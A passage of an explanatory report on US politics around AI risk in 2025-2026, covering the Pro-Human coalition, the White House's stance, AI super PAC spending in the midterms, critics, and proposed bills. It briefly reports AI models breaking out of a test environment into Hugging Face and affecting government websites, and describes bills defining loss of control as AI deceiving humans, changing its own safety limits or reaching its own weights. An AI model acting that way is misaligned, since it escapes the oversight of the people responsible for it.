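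Officials also had a more specific complaint about Anthropic. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on October 8 and published an account on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Either way, the episode hurt Anthropic, whose employees had asked Washington only a month earlier to trust their judgment of the danger.

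The proposal for a select committee outlasted the September panic. On November 20, after the election, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to limit AI early in the next Congress. Three months is too short to show that this surge will last longer than the one in 2023, which took about a year to fade. But the proposal had become more precise by the start of December, when the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, was calling for a committee drawn from both chambers. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* concentrates on AI systems that do AI research, which Hubinger had said worried him most, whereas Gallego had listed nearly every concern about AI.

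## How did left and right come to campaign together?

In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a new advocacy group, bought television ads in Washington that showed clips of Steve Bannon to conservative viewers and clips of Bernie Sanders to liberal ones. Fifteen months later the two men spoke from the same stage at a Washington conference organized by the Future of Life Institute. By then the institute had persuaded church leaders, unions, parents' groups and political broadcasters to join what it calls the "pro-human" movement. These allies agreed that AI companies had too much power and that people had to stay in control of the technology, though many of them talked more about children or jobs than about extinction.

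### Separate ads for each side

The Alliance for Secure AI spent six figures on its two ads, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). In the ad for Fox News and Newsmax, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity," and Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." Bannon then warned that AI would eliminate technology workers. In the ad for MSNBC and CNN, Sanders and the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein talked about lost jobs.

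As The Hill describes the ads, only the conservative one mentions the end of humanity. Extinction may therefore be a subject for conservatives too, contrary to what some advocates assume, although the ad's makers may have chosen that material only because the speakers were Cruz and Musk.

Ads like these let each side hear from people it already trusts, and nobody has to agree with anyone else. A coalition is harder to build because its members have to sign the same text.

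### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute tried to produce such a text at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. About 90 people came, and none knew who else was invited until they walked into the room, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article. The article places the meeting in early January, but the organizers give the dates as January 26 to 28.

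The Future of Life Institute's meeting page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists guests from the left and the right. They include two people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union, the director of Progressive Democrats of America, and Joe Allen, the technology editor of Steve Bannon's program *War Room*. The list also includes a rabbi, a moral theologian, union staff, parents who had lost children, and Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

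The institute employed people to make these connections, including a liaison to American religious groups and someone who did outreach to unions. It was open about this effort with the people it was recruiting. A third employee, Will Jones, wrote in his biography for the meeting that religious communities were "influential avenues for change" and could help build support in both parties.

Richardson, a participant, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, opened by saying that AI could speed up medicine and education if people kept it as a tool. But he said companies were in a "race to replace" human beings, first as workers and eventually as holders of power. He argued that a superintelligent system would absorb power rather than give it to its owner.

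This is a version of the loss-of-control argument, but Aguirre put it in terms of who holds power, which union organizers and ministers already think about. The guests then discussed wealth and democracy, human dignity, and freedom and privacy. Richardson does not mention any discussion of extinction.

Participants were supposed to agree on principles by the end of the meeting. They could influence the list of demands, but the institute itself wrote the preamble framing those demands and used Aguirre's phrase "race to replace" in it.

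### What are the 33 principles?

The institute released the declaration on March 4, 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 short principles under five headings. The table below regroups the principles by main concern.

| Main concern | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of powerful AI | 7 | No superintelligence for now, off-switches, no systems that resist shutdown |
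| Companies' power and responsibility | 9 | No monopolies or bailouts, legal liability for harm |
| Users' rights | 9 | Labels on AI-generated content, privacy, no legal personhood for AI |
| Children, family and community | 5 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment, safety tests for chatbots |
| Work and the economy | 3 | Shared prosperity, democratic decisions about AI's role in work |

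Some principles could go in more than one row. The demand for criminal penalties, for example, covers executives responsible for catastrophes and those responsible for banned products aimed at children. But only about a fifth of the principles mainly concern losing control of AI, however they are sorted. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The closest phrase is a warning against AI that could "irreversibly limit our agency over our future," which resembles the second half of the usual definition of existential risk.

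Still, that fifth includes the document's most drastic demand. Signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Bourgon had proposed nearly the same condition at Schumer's forum in 2023. Less than three years later, a teachers' union and the host of *War Room* had endorsed a text that included it.

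The principles on work are much weaker. Companies would need democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, but the declaration does not directly forbid them to replace their employees. This is surprising, since it begins by condemning the replacement of humans and several unions support it. The declaration also omits copyright, data centers and China, all subjects on which members of the coalition could easily have disagreed.

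### Who signed, and what did they sign?

The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), names the main supporters. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The individuals include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

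Some of these names represent less institutional support than they seem to. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed, but the labor federation itself did not. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual. The Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union both had staff on the guest list in New Orleans, but neither organization signed. The full list also includes a photography business, a Christian school and the Arizona Green Party, and several names appear twice, so the number of organizations is a poor measure of the coalition's strength.

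Signing also commits a group to fairly little. In the New Orleans version, signers "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the Project Liberty Institute added a note that some of the liability and competition provisions needed more work. There is better evidence of what a few of the famous signers think about superintelligence. Bannon, Beck and Rice also signed a separate Future of Life Institute statement calling for its prohibition, which has no long list of other causes that might have attracted them.

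Humans First is one of the groups that connect the coalition to Bannon's audience. Allen, the *War Room* editor on the guest list in New Orleans, and the head of operations at Humans First both endorsed the declaration under the group's name. The group also signed as an organization, alongside ControlAI, PauseAI and others that campaign mainly on catastrophic risk. Attending a meeting and signing a common text show that people were in contact, but not who funds Humans First or decides what it says. These connections therefore don't establish that the risk-focused community was using a conservative group as a front, as a critic of effective altruism might suspect.

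### Taking the message to voters

In February 2026, shortly before it released the declaration, the Future of Life Institute began advertising outside Washington. Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign had a budget of up to $8 million and started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Some of these states were considering their own AI laws. In North Carolina, the institute was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

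Unlike the Alliance for Secure AI, the institute released one message for everybody. In its "Protect What's Human" campaign, it praised the people who built America and told viewers that "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work." The launch announcement did not mention extinction. It quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a chatbot, and who brought the country's first lawsuit against an AI chatbot company.

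That choice looks sensible given the British trial, in which messages about extinction were the least effective at motivating people to act. The institute could not have relied on the published results, because they came out a month after its ads.

The Future of Life Institute also supports people who make social media videos and other posts, through its Digital Media Accelerator. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company, HITRECORD, has a similar fund. Bobby Halick, who works on that fund, wrote in his New Orleans biography that he helps popular creators spread messages about AI safety through "native content," meaning posts in the style their followers are used to. He said the messages covered possible harms and good uses of AI.

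A creator can reach people who would never read a policy paper or watch a hearing. But followers who don't know that an advocacy group supported a post may think it was the creator's own idea. Advocates who accuse technology companies of buying influence can face the same accusation unless creators clearly disclose the support.

Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing." The newspaper added that these new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

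### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The assembly was meant to get Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The institute counted more than 650 people there, while *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate of several hundred.

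Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the speakers announced the day before. Besides Sanders, Bannon and Coxon, they included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican; Representative Greg Casar; and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had lost a congressional primary centered on AI safety. The archbishop of San Francisco, Walter Kim, Garcia, Gordon-Levitt, the actor Ashley Judd and several union leaders were also due to speak.

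Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He also wanted AI executives to stop funding super PACs that oppose candidates who support strict rules.

Bannon spoke next. He agreed that the industry had too much power, and said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs." Before the event, he had told Axios that those oligarchs had "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy." He also agreed with Sanders that Washington was moving too slowly and that AI needed stronger restrictions.

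Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping at a summit the following week that would commit both countries to pausing the development of advanced AI and banning superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. He demanded "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

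Both proposals answer the objection that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped. Sanders wants to persuade China to stop too, and Bannon wants to make it unable to catch up. A president could do some of each, for instance by restricting chips until China agreed to a treaty. But each country would need ways to check that the other was following the treaty, and a complete quarantine would make those harder to arrange. Someone who thinks any country could lose control of superintelligence also has reason to want more than Bannon's plan, because cutting off China would not stop an American company from building it.

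They also wanted different parts of the government to act. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." Sanders was about to introduce his bill with Casar, but his treaty depended on Trump as well, and he called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing."

The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan reported. Her support came during a week of general alarm, so the Assembly may not have influenced her.

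### What holds the coalition together?

The coalition's members are united more by opposition to the AI companies than by a common fear. A union may want to stop the companies from replacing workers, a parent may want to stop them from exploiting children, and an alignment researcher may want to stop them from building something nobody can switch off. All three can demand independent oversight, legal liability and honesty about what AI systems can do. Members can also all call for "human control," although a teacher may mean control over what happens in a classroom and Bourgon means control over a superintelligence.

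Some members see this as a reason to stop arguing about whose worry matters most. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress, who was on the New Orleans guest list, said his organization sees everyone worried about AI as being on the same side, whatever their reason. He called the quarrel between people working on present-day harms and those working on catastrophic risk counterproductive for both. That quarrel had divided Washington in 2023, so it was an achievement to get members of both camps to sign one text.

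The institute's own poll also suggests that the shared demands are popular. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80 percent of 1,004 likely voters preferred a future in which people stay in charge of AI, including 89 percent of Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters. But the question combined human control with privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability, and the only alternative was fast development with few rules. A voter who cared about just one of those protections would probably have given the same answer, so the result is little help in identifying which of them accounts for the broad agreement.

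The questions about single principles are more useful. Sixty-nine percent of voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and only 9 percent disagreed. That was the lowest level of agreement reported for any single principle. Seventy-seven percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. Eighty-three percent wanted people to have a way to shut down powerful systems, a measure that, like the ban, would address loss of control.

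Members agree on principles but want different things. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers has an agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training, which its president, Randi Weingarten, cited to Axios as an example of a solution. A group that negotiates with AI companies and one that wants to stop their main project may not support the same bill, even if both can sign a declaration.

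The coalition could therefore split if Congress acted on only some of its demands. A law about chatbots and children would satisfy many parents but leave companies free to build superintelligence, while a ban on superintelligence would do little for a parent whose child is attached to an existing chatbot. Garcia had already told Axios that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on the internet.

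## Who opposes the risk-focused groups, and what do they argue?

President Trump's White House is the most powerful opponent of the groups that warn about extinction from AI. A week after the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in. Investors and executives in the AI industry have also funded election campaigns against strict rules, and some writers on the left think talk of extinction helps AI companies. People in all three camps suspect that these companies benefit from sounding afraid, though the camps agree on little else.

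### The White House

Trump's main argument is that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he said this in late September 2026. The argument is strongest on the assumption that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever Congress does. American law does not bind Chinese companies, so if it slowed American ones enough, the most capable systems would be Chinese, and Washington would have no say over how safe they were.

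Trump repeated his position several times while Congress was reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation. On September 21 he said that "robots" would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026). On September 27 he had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow down. Amodei had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet (Finley, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*, 2026). Hours before the dinner, Trump summed up his own view as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, *Let's go and let's win*, 2026).

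Two days later Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order binds only federal agencies, but in October he called anyone who used the old term "the enemy" (Stanciuc, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*, 2026).

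On November 6, three days after the midterm elections, Trump said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to expand it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Trump now uses the term for AI in general, so he was not necessarily endorsing the systems that Bernie Sanders wants to ban.

People worried about loss of control reply that winning is worthless if nobody can control what the winner builds. Mark Beall made this point to the House China committee in 2025. The reply depends on the premise that control could fail, so someone who expects companies to solve that problem along the way has good reason to care mostly about China. Even the administration accepts some precautions. Trump's June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models.

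Trump's allies also argue that fear of AI benefits the companies that spread it. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to benefit a company, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

In September 2026 a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families," a jab at the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo also named Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei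 says he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

The memo's charge is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear as a business strategy, which the company could do without believing its own warnings. The memo presented Amodei as the product of an ideology, which would make him sincere. Even if the memo were right about his beliefs, that would not show whether an AI system can escape human control.

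### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the AI industry's largest network of super PACs. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had taken part in the 2024 lobbying campaign, gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). In 2018, Greg Brockman had told Congress that machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly.

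The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the network's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promote them.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who gave Schumer's forum a very low estimate of the risk of extinction, makes a fuller case for a national standard. He writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that one badly designed state law could hold back AI development in all 50 states. He supports a White House proposal to override state limits on AI development while leaving states free to enforce their general consumer protection laws. He would rather restrict harmful uses of AI than the technology itself.

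Ng thinks exaggerated fear has killed people before. He blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear power, which he says led to millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other fuels. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to campaigners who test messages on the public and use whichever works. He cites the British trial in which the extinction message came last, and he expects campaigners to switch to messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

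His analogy with nuclear power assumes that the fears about AI are overblown, which is the point in dispute. The rules he prefers, which would regulate uses of AI, would also have come too late to stop OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during a test, before any customer had used the models.

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law aimed at the largest AI developers. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give the industry a nominee who opposed such laws.

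The network was much less active after that, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finishing with just over $20 million in the bank. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

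However, money can influence members of Congress even if it is never spent. These groups are modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge reserve in 2024 and used it against a few prominent critics. Seeing this was enough to influence other members. Leading the Future says it wants compromise, noting that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate and that the group has supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

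### Who pays for the other side?

Public First, a rival network founded a few months later, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

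Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, and Reuters reported a gift of $20 million in July 2026. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. The condition keeps the company's name off campaign ads but may have little practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying, other donors can give more to the super PACs.

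Some money on this side comes from people with no stake in an AI company. The Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future raise money. He did not want politicians to keep quiet about AI for fear of a wealthy opponent.

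The side that favors rules probably spent more on elections. Curi reported that AI safety groups and donors had put $48 million into races by mid-October. Two weeks later, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put spending by pro-AI groups at just over $29 million. The figures are not fully comparable, because Curi's includes gifts from individuals and Rouhandeh's covers only direct spending on candidates. But they don't fit the common picture of a poor safety movement facing a rich industry in elections, though lobbying is different.

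### What happened in the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Both sides of the AI fight spent money in at least three races that cycle. The sums below come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Groups favoring AI rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores (Public First) | Bores lost |
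| Florida 25th | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | $857,426 for Scott Singer, a Republican (Public First) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election (Guardrails Alliance) | Don Davis, a Democrat, won |

The groups favoring rules spent more in all three races, but their candidates lost two of them. The industry backed the Democrat in Florida and the Republican in North Carolina. Democrats won both of those November races, so party explains the results better than AI money does.

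The same problem affects almost every other race. The industry's most expensive loss in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, and he lost his seat. But Public First also spent $960,000 to help a Republican in an Alabama primary, and he lost to a Democrat in November. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, another Republican it had supported, won. zroe1's list from January describes Ricketts as focused mainly on winning the AI race, so Public First also supports people who don't share its fears.

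Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," even though most Republicans supported by either network lost. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes Republican losses to the war with Iran and rising costs. Before the vote, Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, had said to look for whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly see the money as a central reason. Many such candidates lost, but nobody has shown that AI money was the reason.

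There is better evidence that voters were angry about data centers. Stan reported that they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that this anger helped shape key races, though few of these voters were asked about extinction.

Claims about win rates deserve particular suspicion. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake's boast that it had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races, and found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats in the general election, so a high success rate there would be weak evidence of its power.

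### Critics on the left

Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of existential risk is convenient for tech executives whether or not they believe it, because it lets them avoid dealing with the harms AI already causes, such as pollution from data centers and its use in war. She adds that such talk presents the future as a choice between apocalypse and salvation, and that both versions make the companies the most important actors in the world.

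Lennard finds the timing suspicious. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as left and right were uniting against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But the warnings also came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and days after Coxon resigned, and those events explain the timing at least as well. If executives hoped to distract people from data centers, the ballot measures suggest they failed.

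Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also count against the distraction argument, since stories about extinction did not make people less worried about immediate harms. The House still put a present-day problem first in September, when the only AI measure Speaker Johnson planned to bring to the floor concerned data centers.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that panic is the worst setting for making policy, and they ask why officials do not simply use the laws they have. An advantage of this approach is that prosecutors and regulators can act without waiting for 60 senators to agree on a new law. Breaking into another company's computers, for example, is already a crime.

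However, existing law mostly applies after the damage is done. A court can make a company pay for a hacked server, and the prospect of paying may make other companies more careful. Neither helps if the first serious failure is irreversible, which is what the risk-focused groups fear. The government can enforce old laws now and also write new ones for advanced systems. The Pro-Human Declaration calls for both legal liability and a ban on superintelligence.

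### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for protection?

People who distrust the companies' warnings often conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that the warnings serve as marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors and customers. The other is that the companies want rules that will keep out their rivals.

If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound calmer in private than in public, and the warnings should bring in money. Coxon reported that executives sounded more worried in private, and colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported his account. Evan Hubinger's public admission that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence is also hard to explain as advertising. Internal documents showing executives laughing at their own warnings would be strong evidence that the warnings were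 marketing, but none have surfaced.

The financial evidence is more ambiguous. AI stocks fell during the September alarm, as Lennard acknowledges, and Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027, citing safety. That looks costly, but Wimbish and Dayen point out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both spending money very fast, so a slowdown might suit them financially, and safety would be a more flattering reason to give. The safety explanation would be more believable if OpenAI's accounts showed that it was in good shape to sell shares when it postponed the sale, and less believable if the company went on training larger models just as quickly.

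Anthropic refused to drop its objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. An appeals court rejected its challenge on September 25, 2026. This is evidence that the company will sometimes give up business for its stated values, but the dispute was about how the military might use AI, not about extinction.

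If the protection claim is right, a company will support rules that hurt smaller rivals and resist rules that hurt itself. OpenAI's president helped pay for the main campaign against strict rules, which makes little sense if OpenAI's warnings are a bid for regulation. Anthropic fits the claim better because it funds a group that lobbies for rules. But the candidate Public First spent the most on had written a law regulating the largest developers, including Anthropic, and such a law would do little to shut out startups. Ng's version of the charge is harder to dismiss. He says big AI companies use talk of danger to block open-source projects that compete with their products, and a ban on releasing powerful open models would remove some of their cheapest competition.

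The best evidence for the protection claim is Amodei's suggestion, in his September essay, that the biggest AI companies should be allowed to coordinate on slowing down. Wimbish and Dayen call this a cartel, and competitors who agree to hold back a product do usually break antitrust law. But such an agreement might also solve the problem Coxon had described, that no company will slow down alone. So a company might ask for this permission out of either fear or greed.

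Neither claim can account for everyone who is afraid. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell do not sell AI models, and Nick Bostrom was writing about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. There is only weak evidence that marketing explains why people inside these companies are worried. Commercial interest more plausibly explains some of the remedies their executives prefer. Congress could test that by allowing coordination only under government supervision, for a limited time, and with no restriction on smaller developers whose models are far less capable. A company that mainly wanted to slow down safely would have little reason to refuse these conditions.

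## What has the attention changed in law and government?

Ten years after Ted Cruz's hearing, Congress has not passed a law restricting how companies develop the most advanced AI. Presidents have gone further. Joe Biden required companies to report their safety tests, and Donald Trump repealed that rule on his first day back in office. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, though for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

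### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed his executive order, which RAND had helped to shape, on October 30, 2023. It relied on a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 total computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order applied to models that might help people make weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, and to models that might evade human control through deception, but it did not mention extinction.

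Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. Its reporting rule, the strongest federal rule to come out of the alarm of 2023, had lasted less than 15 months. Trump called the rule one of Biden's most "radical practices," according to Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

Some testing continued under agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. But these agreements did not cover other leading companies or require anyone to publish the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

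### Three attempts at licensing or testing

In September 2023, four months after Sam Altman asked their subcommittee for a licensing agency, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would require companies building models like GPT-4 to get a license from an independent body and make them liable for harm. The senators also wanted to protect children and keep advanced technology from China. The outline did not mention extinction, and the senators never turned the whole of it into a bill.

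Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues proposed a narrower framework in April 2024, the month the Center for AI Policy published its model bill. They wanted federal oversight of the largest models to stop people from using them for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The framework did not address loss of control. That December they introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a Senate bill that would have placed the new office in the Commerce Department. Its short title began "Preserving American Dominance." The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

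Hawley and Blumenthal directly addressed loss of control in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them, including code, training data and the trained model if the department asked. Officials would test how likely the systems were to cause serious incidents, such as escaping human control. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for refusing. According to LegisTrack, the program would run for seven years and prepare Congress for the possibility of intervening if AI approached superintelligence.

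MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill "an exciting step" toward preventing existential risks. But the bill's main purpose was to inform Congress. The department would study the systems and recommend rules, which Congress would still have to pass. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, and LegisLetter records no action after that.

### The kill switch bill

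Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill of July 2026, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give officials power to act immediately. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to shut the system down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

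After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to limit or shut down the system. The company could appeal, first to the secretary and then to a federal court, but asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." This exception is strange because the sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a reason for the bill, and that break-in began during a test. OpenAI could argue that the exception covered it. Officials could answer that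 the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

Another gap is models that a company uses only internally. The bill covers companies that offer a system to outsiders, so a laboratory might be able to use an unreleased model for AI research without an off-switch. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was most worried about this kind of research. The secretary could widen the definitions by rule, though, and would have to review them every year.

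Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the "AI Kill Switch" bill "a great step in the right direction" but said that addressing the risk of extinction would need more work, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu told CNBC that he wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It will expire if it does not pass by early January.

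### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar gave the risk of human extinction as their main reason for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When they introduced it on September 23, Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity."

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first is a system that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work. The second is any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. This definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its goals, so even a perfectly obedient system could be illegal. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had described a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which would have covered AGI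 as well.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity, so the bill also bans systems with warning signs. It calls these "superintelligence precursor characteristics," meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly speed it up
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
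- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

One such trait would be enough to make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy the system, even inside a company.

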